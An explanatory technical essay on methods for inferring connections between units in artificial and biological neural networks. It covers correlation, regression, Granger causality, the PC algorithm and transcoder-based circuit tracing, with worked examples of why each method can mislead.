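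These figures are best read as percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points. The model with 1.5 billion parameters normally answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Losing 57.5 per cent of that leaves an accuracy of about 25 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve with four options per question. Losing 57.5 percentage points would have left an accuracy near zero. If all five models fell to chance, the smallest and largest losses would correspond to initial accuracies of about 46 and 83 per cent. The larger losses may therefore only reflect higher initial accuracy.

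Outlier activations may explain the hubs. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), trained language models have a handful of units whose activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These massive activations occur at a single position in the text and hardly vary with the input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models Zheng and colleagues tested, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

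A single extreme value can dominate a correlation. Suppose two units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 over 499 tokens, but both have an activation of 100 on one further token. Their correlation over all 500 tokens is about 0.95. Any units with massive activations on the same token would therefore appear strongly connected, even if they had nothing else in common. A rank correlation such as Spearman's would be close to zero.

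Silencing such units can also badly damage a model for reasons unrelated to their correlations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes massive activations as built-in constants that direct the model's attention to particular tokens. When these were set to zero, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) ranged from about 5 to more than 20 million across models. Random units are therefore a weak control for hubs, because a random draw will rarely include a unit with such large activations. A stronger control would silence units with equally large activations but weaker correlations.

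Even if the hubs aren't outliers, the experiment shows that the model depends on them, but not that they form a module. A unit that everything depends on will be active in every task, correlate with many other units and cause great damage when silenced. Silencing a module should damage only that module's function. Zheng and colleagues state that they have not yet identified modularity in their graphs, but they found signs of specialisation. The average graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering resembled one another more than they resembled the graph for law. However, the correlations between the average graphs for all ten subjects were above 0.9, so most of the pattern was common to every subject.

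*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, cited in the section on decoding for its six "an" units, explicitly separates hubs from modules. It connects neurons that influence the same predictions, which is a downstream measure in Lange and colleagues' terms. For each of 10 million prompts, the researchers estimated each neuron's influence on Llama-3.1-8B's next word by multiplying the neuron's activation by the prediction's sensitivity to that activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together.

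Raw counts of how often two neurons appear together would favour neurons that appear in many prompts. Two unrelated neurons that each appear in 20 per cent of the 10 million prompts would coincide in about 400,000 of them by chance. If each appeared in only 1,000 prompts, the expected number would be 0.1, so 50 joint appearances would be strong evidence of a connection. The researchers therefore scored each pair by how far its count exceeded the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. After clustering the neurons, they removed 17 "always on" ones, which were among the most influential in more than 20 per cent of prompts.

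They tested the resulting groups on another 10 million prompts. A group passed on a prompt if it met two conditions. Silencing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and silencing all other neurons of the same type in those layers, except the "always on" neurons, had to leave the prediction largely unchanged. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" group passed, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". Another group, with nine neurons in nine layers, determined whether the model predicted "is" or "are" after "there". The groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3 per cent of the prompts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3 per cent. In the remaining prompts, the computation may involve too many neurons for this method, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

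## Can regression between units recover the pathways that connect them?

Correlation can't distinguish a unit that drives another from one that only shares its inputs, so some analysts use regression instead. They predict each unit's activation from the activations of many other units at once, and the resulting table of coefficients is the network's regression connectivity.

Neuroscientists developed these methods because they usually can't see the connections between the cells they record. In an artificial network, every connection weight is stored in a file, so estimating the connections may seem odd.

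### Why estimate connections when the weights are known?

A connection weight describes a single step between two units, but most questions about pathways concern units several layers apart. The number of routes between two units grows quickly with the number of layers separating them. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, a billion routes lead from one unit to another four layers later, because each route can pass through any unit in each of the three layers between.

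The influence along a route also depends on the input, because of the nonlinear functions between layers. A common one, the rectifier (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x feeds a middle unit m = max(0, x + g), where g comes from elsewhere in the network, and y = 3m. If g is 1, raising x from 0 to 1 raises y from 3 to 6. If g is −5, the same change in x leaves y at 0, even though the connection weights are still 1 and 3.

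An analyst may therefore want to summarize how much one unit influences another over the inputs the network usually receives, and regression seems to be a way to do this.

### Contribution analysis

An early alternative used the connection weights and the activations together. According to Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989 to study a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. For each input, the contribution of a unit to an output is

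contribution = activation × outgoing weight × sign of the correct output

A unit with an activation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 5 contributes 0.5, while a unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.05 contributes 0.2. Activation alone would understate the first unit's relative contribution, and weight alone would understate the second's. Multiplying each contribution by the sign of the correct output makes it positive when it pushes the output towards the right answer and negative when it pushes the output away from it.

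Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that grow during training. The training algorithm adds hidden units one at a time, each in its own layer, and connects each to every later layer. Shultz and Elman calculated all the contributions for every input and applied principal components analysis, which finds the few weighted sums that capture most of the variation in a large table.

One task was to tell whether exactly one of two numbers between 0 and 1 was above 0.5. Two components sorted the 100 inputs into four clusters, one for each combination of high and low. No single hidden unit was responsible for a cluster, and the researchers described the units' role as interactive and distributed. Other networks classified the sum of two digits as greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In those networks, the hidden unit had the more specific role of mainly distinguishing equal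 from unequal. The addition didn't require a hidden unit, because every unit adds up its inputs.

Including the sign of the correct output as a factor in an analysis can also hide what a network does. Shultz and Elman trained networks to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on, and concluded that this factor obscured part of the solution and that leaving it out might help. The network doesn't receive the correct answer when it processes an input.

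Without the sign, contributions describe the last step exactly, because they and any constant term add up to the number that the output unit receives. But they leave out a hidden unit's effect through other hidden units. Suppose h1 has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1 to the output, so it contributes 2. If h2 = 3 × h1 and has a weight of 0.5 to the output, h2 contributes 3. Removing h1 would lower the output by 5, because h2 would also become zero.

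### Regression, partial correlation and Granger causality

Regression connectivity predicts a downstream unit's activation from a weighted sum of other units' activations, just as a linear decoder predicts a label. In a chain where u drives m and m drives v, each with some noise of its own, u and v are correlated. But a regression that predicts v from both u and m gives u a coefficient of zero, because u doesn't improve the prediction once m is known.

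Partial correlation follows the same idea on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the correlation between two units after removing from each the part that the other units can predict. With one other unit z, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. Unlike a regression coefficient, it has no direction. In a feedforward network the order of the layers supplies one, since a later layer can't influence an earlier one.

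Recurrent networks allow influence in both directions, so analysts use the order of events in time. Granger causality compares two predictions of y's next value. One uses the past of y (and of any other recorded units), and the other also uses the past of x. Its strength is

ln(error variance without x / error variance with x)

If the past of x halves the error variance, the strength is ln 2, or 0.69. If it doesn't help, the strength is zero.

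Despite its name, this measures prediction. Suppose an unpredictable signal z reaches x after one step and y after two. Then y repeats the value x had one step earlier, so the past of x predicts y perfectly, although neither affects the other.

### When is regression exact?

A unit computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. An analyst who records this result before the nonlinear function, along with the activations of all the units that feed it, can recover the connection weights exactly by linear regression. This requires enough different inputs, and no upstream unit's activation can be a weighted sum of the others. Under these conditions, the regression solves a set of simultaneous equations with one solution, which gives the same weights the analyst could read from the model file.

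Regression is no longer exact if the analyst records the target after the nonlinear function. Suppose s = 2h1 − h2, the unit's activation is max(0, s), and h1 and h2 follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The regression coefficients are the connection weights multiplied by the share of inputs for which the unit is active. Here that share is a half, so the coefficients are 1 and −0.5. If a constant term lowered s by one standard deviation, the unit would be active for 16 per cent of inputs and the coefficients would be 0.32 and −0.16. Two units that differ only in this constant would therefore seem to have very different incoming weights. When the upstream activations don't follow a bell curve, even the ratio of the coefficients may be wrong.

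The same rule applies to the route from x to y through m. If x and g are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, the coefficient of x is 1.5. But for any given input, a small change in x changes y by either three times as much or not at all.

A model with a suitable nonlinear function can do better. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) considers neurons that are either silent or active. It derives the most random model that matches a neuron's average activity and its correlation with each input separately. This model is logistic regression, which has the same form as an artificial neuron. It reproduces a neuron that is active only when both of two inputs are on, and one that is active when at least one is on.

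Linear regression fails for a neuron that is active when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the four input combinations are equally common, the neuron is active half the time whether a given input is on or off, so the regression gives both inputs zero weight. Yet switching either input always changes the neuron's state. A single artificial unit that thresholds a weighted sum of its inputs can't compute this function, but a network with a hidden layer can, so the problem can arise when an analyst skips a layer.

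The weights can also be unreliable when the predictions are good. In recordings of 1,485 neurons from the mouse hippocampus, Lynn needed only 214 of the other neurons to predict a typical neuron's activity, and they explained over 90 per cent of its variability. But he warns against equating the weights with the strengths of synapses, because unrecorded neurons could affect the weights.

### A common cause

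The simplest way to get a false connection is to leave out something that drives both units. Suppose

x = z + e1 and y = z + e2

where z has a variance of 1 and the independent noise terms e1 and e2 each have a variance of 0.25. Neither x nor y affects the other. Their covariance is 1 and the variance of x is 1.25, so regressing y on x alone gives a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8. If z goes into the regression too, the weight of x falls to 0. The partial correlation also falls to 0, since x and y have a correlation of 0.8, each has a correlation of 0.894 with z, and 0.894² is 0.8.

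Now suppose the analyst records z with noise of its own, also with a variance of 0.25. The noisy z and x predict the true z equally well, so the regression gives them the same weight, β. Solving 1.25β + β = 1 gives β = 0.44.

| Used to predict y | Weight of x (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| x only | 0.8 |
| x and z, recorded exactly | 0 |
| x and z, recorded with noise variance 0.01 | 0.04 |
| x and z, recorded with noise variance 0.25 | 0.44 |

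More data would only make the estimates of these numbers more precise. Stronger correlations can make the problem worse. If all three noise variances fall to 0.01, the weight of x rises to 0.498, because x becomes a better copy of z.

Analysts can read the activations of an artificial network without noise, but they often simplify them. They may average each unit over a text, or include only some of the units that carry the common cause. An imperfect summary of z leaves a false connection between x and y just as a noisy recording does. (Decoders give weight to units without signal for a related reason.)

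In the brain, most of the common causes are unrecorded neurons. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, call this a major roadblock and propose recording many different subsets of neurons briefly, one after another. Without a design like this, the data may not be enough to determine the connections. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* describes two small circuits that differ in crucial ways but produce nearly identical interactions between the recorded neurons.

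### Redundant units

Redundant units cause the same trouble here as in decoding. Suppose again that h3 copies h1 in the unrotated dot network, but only h1 connects to the output for a, so the connection weights are 1 for h1 and 0 for h3. Ridge splits the weight equally between them, which halves the weight for h1 and adds a false connection from h3. LASSO's choice between exact copies is arbitrary and may depend on the order of the units in the table. If it selects h3, it reports a false connection from h3 and misses the real one from h1.

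Regression can in principle distinguish upstream units that are near-copies of each other, but it needs a lot of data if the target contains any noise. When two upstream units have a correlation of 0.999, the standard error of each coefficient is about 22 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, so reaching the same precision takes about 500 times as much data.

The errors can also be systematic. *Resolving Non-identifiability Mitigates Bias in Models of Neural Tuning and Functional Coupling* examined models that predict a neuron's activity from both outside stimuli and other neurons. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, common fitting methods often overestimated the influence of other neurons and underestimated that of the stimuli. Deciding which weights to include before estimating their sizes reduced this bias.

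### Routes that cancel

Regression can also miss a connection that exists. Suppose

m = x + e and y = x − m

so that x reaches y directly with a weight of 1 and through m with a weight of −1. The two routes cancel, leaving y = −e. Regressing y on x gives a weight of 0.

Zero is the correct value for how much y changes when x changes and the other units respond. With x = 3 and e = 0.5, m is 3.5 and y is −0.5. Setting x to zero lowers m to 0.5 and leaves y at −0.5. But it would be wrong to conclude that no pathway runs from x to y. If the analyst sets x to zero and holds m at 3.5, y changes to −3.5.

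Including m in the regression would reveal both routes, with weights of 1 for x and −1 for m. But the analyst has to know that m matters, and the zero weight for x in the regression without m gives no reason to look for m. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in a network with random weights, but a trained network could learn to ignore an unwanted signal by subtracting it.

### Why recording every unit isn't enough

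An analyst who records every unit and has plenty of data still can't assume the weights are trustworthy. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that even sophisticated methods, given unlimited data from every cell in a circuit, tend to infer connections between cells that are strongly correlated but not connected.

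The error arises when the model used for inference differs from the way the network works. Suppose z drives two units through rectifiers, so that x = max(0, z) and y = max(0, z), and nothing connects x and y. The analyst records all three units without noise. A linear regression of y on x and z gives x a weight of 1 and z a weight of 0, even though z drives y and x does not. This happens because x always equals y, while no multiple of z reproduces the rectified signal. In a feedforward network the analyst could exclude x because it lies in the same layer as y, but in a recurrent network any unit may connect to any other, so x can't be excluded on that basis.

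Das and Fiete simulated a ring of neurons in which the connection weight between two neurons depended on their distance apart, following the same rule all round the ring. They then multiplied all the weights by a single factor. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) reports that the network resembled a sensory circuit with weak weights, amplified its input with medium weights, and resembled a memory circuit with strong weights, forming activity patterns of its own. In this last case, a wide range of methods inferred connections between unconnected neurons. The activity of neurons in different parts of a pattern rises and falls together even if they are far apart on the ring.

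In *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, Yoon (2025) measured such errors in a similar ring of 100 simulated neurons, all recorded for 4.8 million time steps. One method was a generalised linear model, which predicts each neuron's firing rate by passing a weighted sum of recent activity through a fixed nonlinear function. Its estimated weights had an error of 0.244, where 0 is a perfect match after rescaling. The estimates included connections between neurons that were weakly connected or not connected at all.

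Yoon's own method uses a more flexible neural network that estimates a connection strength for every pair of neurons while learning to predict their activity. It reduced the error to 0.061 and predicted the activity better. The lower error fits Das and Fiete's explanation, since a more flexible model leaves less mismatch. But Yoon's model also assumed that the connection between two neurons is equally strong in both directions, which is true of the ring but not of most artificial networks.

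As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose changing the data. They suppress the whole circuit with a simple input, which pushes it far from its usual state, and record what happens shortly afterwards. This presumably helps because suppression breaks up the pattern that made unconnected neurons vary together. They write that with enough data of this kind, even a simple correlation could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) adds that experimenters would not need to control each neuron separately. An earlier version of the study, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also names strong injected noise as a promising remedy.

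In an artificial network, an analyst can add a different random number to each unit on every input. Suppose the analyst adds a random number r to x in the common-cause example and regresses y on r. The weight is 0, even if z is unknown, because r could affect y only through x, and x does not drive y. If x drove y with a weight of 0.5, the regression would give 0.5. This works because the analyst chose r at random, which makes the procedure an experiment.

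### Testing predictive models against a known circuit

Yoon's more accurate predictions came with more accurate connections, but the two don't always go together. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this with a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. The simulation includes a body, eyes and a neural circuit whose connections the researchers all knew. They recorded 36 units at 400,000 time points, under four combinations of motion seen by the two eyes. They used three combinations for fitting and ordinary testing, and the fourth for testing on unfamiliar stimuli.

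A language model wrote programs to predict the units' activity and kept revising the most accurate ones. The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but its predictions were much worse for the unfamiliar stimuli.

The researchers then compared the program's connections with the true ones by measuring how a small change in each unit would alter the activity of every other unit, both in the program and in the simulated circuit. In the circuit, a late group of units gets its input from an earlier group, and the late units don't influence one another. The program largely missed the connections from the earlier group. Instead, it predicted the late units from one another's past activity, through connections that don't exist in the circuit. Late units that respond to the same stripes have similar past activity, so the program could use that activity in place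 of the input that drives them.

A second search used a list of which connections existed, without their strengths or signs. The best program from this search recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller, and it performed much better on the unfamiliar stimuli. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the list showed that the late units had no connections to one another, but the search had to infer the signs and strengths.

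One control experiment shows that predictive accuracy can favor the wrong model. The researchers gave the true circuit the past activity of the units but removed the signals from the eyes, and it predicted worse than a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its recent average. Without visual input the circuit's activity dies away, while the real activity continued because the fish was still watching the stripes.

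*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* built a model of the fruit fly's visual system with the measured connections between 64 cell types, and trained the model's unknown properties so that it could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity in 26 studies. The paper also shows that this strategy is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to few others. In an artificial network, the connections are already known, but knowing them often isn't informative, because every unit in a standard fully connected layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The information is in the values of the weights, and once those are known, there is nothing left to infer about direct connections.

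### Where inference has succeeded

Connections can be inferred from activity in some circuits. In *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks* (2024), one simulated neuron drove two others, which became highly correlated, and the method correctly found no connection between those two. In a chain of three neurons, it found the two direct connections and did not mistake the first neuron's indirect influence on the last for a direct one. Every neuron in these circuits was recorded, so no common cause was missing from the data.

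Real neurons are a harder test because nobody designed them to fit a model. Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful prediction of a physiological circuit with known connectivity from spiking activity*, studied a three-neuron circuit that controls rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. Earlier work had found that methods based on linear models typically get its connections wrong. Gerhard and colleagues instead modelled the chance that each neuron fires at each moment, which suits cells that communicate in brief pulses, and predicted the circuit's known connections. The improvement came from a better match between model and circuit, as we would expect from Das and Fiete's argument.

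The most surprising success involves missing neurons. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, simulated 1,000 neurons, recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours, and recovered direct connections between pairs of recorded neurons. Their method relies on speed. Every connection smooths the signal that passes through it, so rapid fluctuations fade with each step. If one step passed on a tenth of the fastest fluctuations, a route of two steps would pass on a hundredth. At high frequencies the correlation between neurons i and j therefore depends almost entirely on their direct connections:

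C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

Here C_ij is the correlation between the two neurons at a given frequency, C_ii and C_jj describe the fluctuations of each neuron alone, and V_ij is the effective connection from j to i. The effective connection depends on both the connection weight and how strongly the receiving neuron responds. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the direction of time.

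The derivation requires the overall activity to be steady and the neurons to fire largely independently. This excludes networks whose activity forms changing large-scale patterns. Wakhloo and Mizera point out that the same network may meet these conditions with some inputs but not others. The method also needs signals that take time to travel. A feedforward network computes each layer once for each input, so its activations contain no fast and slow fluctuations to compare.

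### Weights defined as effects of interventions

The methods so far estimate a weight and leave open what it means. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, start from a definition. The weight from u to v is how much the expected activity of v would change per unit of change in u, if someone set u from outside:

weight = d/dx E[v(t′) | u(t) set to x]

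Here t′ is a later time than t. Estimating this without performing the intervention requires knowing which other units to include in the regression. Their time-aware PC algorithm infers these units from the data. It builds on the PC algorithm, which links two variables only if they remain dependent no matter which other variables one holds fixed.

The time-aware version treats each neuron at each time step as a separate variable, up to a maximum delay that the analyst chooses. With 1,000 neurons and delays of up to two steps, this makes 3,000 variables and about 4.5 million pairs. The method applies the PC algorithm to a randomly chosen stretch of the recording and reverses any arrow that points backwards in time. Then it merges the time steps, so that neuron u has a link to neuron v if u at any time step has a link to v at the same or a later step. The merged graph can contain feedback loops,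 which the ordinary PC algorithm can't represent.

The algorithm estimates the weights, repeats the process on other stretches, and keeps the links that appear often enough. It then discards links whose average weight is less than a tenth of the largest.

If the activations follow a joint normal distribution, the weight from u to v is the coefficient of u in a regression of v on u and the "parents" of u, the variables with arrows pointing to u. The regression must include the parents because they may be common causes of u and v. In the common-cause example, z is the parent of x, so the method regresses y on x and z and correctly gives x a coefficient of 0.

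The time-aware algorithm leaves units on the way from u to v out of the regression, because they carry part of u's effect on v. Suppose u drives m with a weight of 2, m drives v with a weight of 3, and u also drives v directly with a weight of 1. A regression of v on both u and m gives u a weight of 1. If u has no parents, the algorithm regresses v on u alone and gets 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, provided the signals arrive at the same time by both routes. Both numbers are correct, since 1 is the weight of the direct connection and 7 is how much v would rise if u were raised by 1.

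Biswas and Shlizerman tested the algorithm on simulated circuits of four neurons, with 25 simulations of each kind. They scored each method by the percentage of true links it found minus the percentage of absent links it wrongly reported.

| Simulated circuit | Granger causality | Ordinary PC algorithm | Time-aware PC algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bell-curve noise | 33 | 59 | 100 |
| Nonlinear | 33 | 61 | 100 |
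| Recurrent neural network | 17 | 30 | 67 |

Granger causality produced no false links in these tests but missed most of the true ones. The time-aware algorithm did best throughout, but it was clearly less reliable on the recurrent network, the circuit most like the networks in this field. All the circuits were tiny, and the methods used recordings of every neuron.

The algorithm needs two strong assumptions. The first is causal sufficiency, which means that the recording includes every common cause of two or more recorded units. Biswas and Shlizerman mention an alternative algorithm that tolerates missing common causes, but it can't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. The second is faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only when the pattern of links implies it. The rules of Weichwald and colleagues also assume faithfulness. Routes that cancel violate it,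 because x and y are independent despite being connected. In that example the algorithm would draw no link between them.

Trained networks also violate faithfulness in a more basic way, because most of them compute without noise. Suppose m = 2u and v = 3m exactly. Fixing u also fixes m, so v appears to be independent of m given u. For the same reason, v appears to be independent of u given m. The PC algorithm would remove both links and leave v with no causes. Exact copies such as h1 and h3 cause the same problem. The simulated circuits avoided it because each neuron had its own random noise.

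An analyst can add such noise to an artificial network, but that is already an intervention. A simpler approach is to measure the effect in the definition directly, by running the network on an input, changing u, running it again on the same input and recording the change in v. This approach requires no assumptions about missing causes or faithfulness, and it gives a separate answer for each input.

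## Do the weights of a network trained to imitate a layer show that layer's pathways?

Running a network twice measures one effect on one input. The result can be hard to interpret because many units in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers who want a more readable account of a layer often train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate it, then trace pathways through the transcoder instead of the layer.

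### A regression that learns its own features

Most transcoders imitate a multilayer perceptron (MLP) inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP passes each token's vector through a wide set of hidden units. A transcoder receives the MLP's input, x, and is trained to predict the MLP's output.

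Each of the transcoder's own units, called features, has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the prediction:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ) and ŷ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation and bᵢ is a constant. In the form given by *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), training minimises

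‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so only a few of the many features respond to any one input.

Training a transcoder would be a linear regression of the layer's outputs on the features, with the decoder vectors as predictive weights, if the encoder vectors were fixed. Because the transcoder also learns the features, the regression is nonlinear. The penalty resembles LASSO's but applies to activations rather than weights, so a feature can depend on every upstream unit as long as it is rarely active. Training uses only the layer's inputs and outputs, not the connection weights between them, so redundancy among the inputs can make the results misleading, as in other regressions.

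In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They found the transcoders' features at least as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from those same activations. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder features significantly easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders.

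### Reading the weights as links

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a later feature can read what an earlier one wrote. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The part in brackets is called a virtual weight. If dᵢ is (1, 0.5) and eⱼ is (2, −1), the virtual weight is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and an activation of 4 contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6. The contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight, as in Sanger's contribution analysis. Dunefsky and colleagues value the formula because it separates what depends on the input (the activation) from what doesn't (the virtual weight).

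In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such links to trace how a language model produces a single answer. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their sparsity penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it approximates the number of active features.

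The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's for 50 per cent of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

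To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model". They add back the transcoder's exact error at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original run. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), this model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input.

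Suppose a layer outputs 10 on the chosen prompt and the transcoder predicts 8. The error term is set to the difference, 2, so the total is correct. It would be correct whatever the transcoder predicted, so it is no evidence that the transcoder works like the layer. On another prompt, where the layer outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 6, the same error term gives a total of 8 instead of 5.

The links in this local model form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each link is the contribution of one node to another, including contributions that attention carries between tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

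For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to give a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the sum's size. Together they favour 95 as the answer.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". In simple models, this happens because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

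### Equal predictions, different mechanisms

A transcoder can predict a layer's output perfectly on its training data and still compute it in another way. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the extent to which the two mechanisms match. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. He demonstrated it with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two hidden units per input:

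|xᵢ| = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

Each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data recovered the layer's units almost exactly. Olah then replaced 5 per cent of the training data with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The new transcoder had a feature that responded to p and output p, and its features for the first three inputs no longer responded to p. The original layer has no unit for p, so this "datapoint feature" describes something the layer doesn't do.

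The datapoint feature appears because the sparsity penalty favors fewer active features. The layer's own method needs three active features for p, while the datapoint feature is enough by itself. Olah found that such features depend on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

A simplified version with three nonnegative inputs shows the consequences. Suppose the transcoder has a datapoint feature, max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which adds its activation to all three outputs. It also has a feature, max(0, x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.6x3), which adds its activation to the first output, and matching features for the other two outputs.

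| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

If the training data contained only p and inputs with a single non-zero number, this transcoder would make no errors and use at most one feature at a time. It would still be wrong about (1, 1, 0) and about what happens near p, where lowering the first input lowers all three outputs.

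The layer and the transcoder give equal outputs at p, but their Jacobians there differ. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. The layer's has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's has ones everywhere. If we treat each table as a list of nine numbers, the cosine between them is 3/(√3 × 3) = 0.58.

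Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians. This removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. He presents the work as preliminary, and the toy layer is far simpler than any layer in a language model.

Cross-layer transcoders can also turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small network with a known mechanism. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later one turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer feature for "Dallas" could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both predictions would be right, and the transcoder would need one active feature instead of two. But its graph would link "Dallas" directly to "Austin", wrongly implying that the model doesn't need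 the intermediate step.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, transcoders trained on each layer separately produced a chain of seven links between Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides any later interaction between the features for Copenhagen and Denmark.

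### How closely do transcoders match real layers?

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model in which they could check a transcoder's features against known units. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 units in each MLP to be active at a time. The MLP's output is then exactly the sum of eight known vectors, the kind of description a transcoder is supposed to find. They trained a transcoder on one layer, also with 8,192 features and only eight active at a time.

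The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01. But when the researchers matched each unit's output vector with the most similar decoder vector, the average cosine was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. With 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space, the average cosine would be about 0.24. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a cosine of 0.465. The transcoder had therefore learned a good deal about the layer's units, but much less than you would expect from its prediction error.

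Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate in ordinary language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Almost all the agreement came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP unit. The remaining features alone gave a cosine of only about 0.05.

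They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initial weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, only 22,000 did, and nearly half of these were neuron features. Both transcoders in a pair were trained on the same layer, so a feature that depends on the initial weights is weak evidence about that layer.

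A transcoder with a low Jacobian cosine may still be right about some of what matters. Olah argues that a perfect match between its Jacobian and the layer's may not be desirable, because units that serve several features add side effects to the layer's own Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski also caution that they measured responses to very small changes, not to larger interventions.

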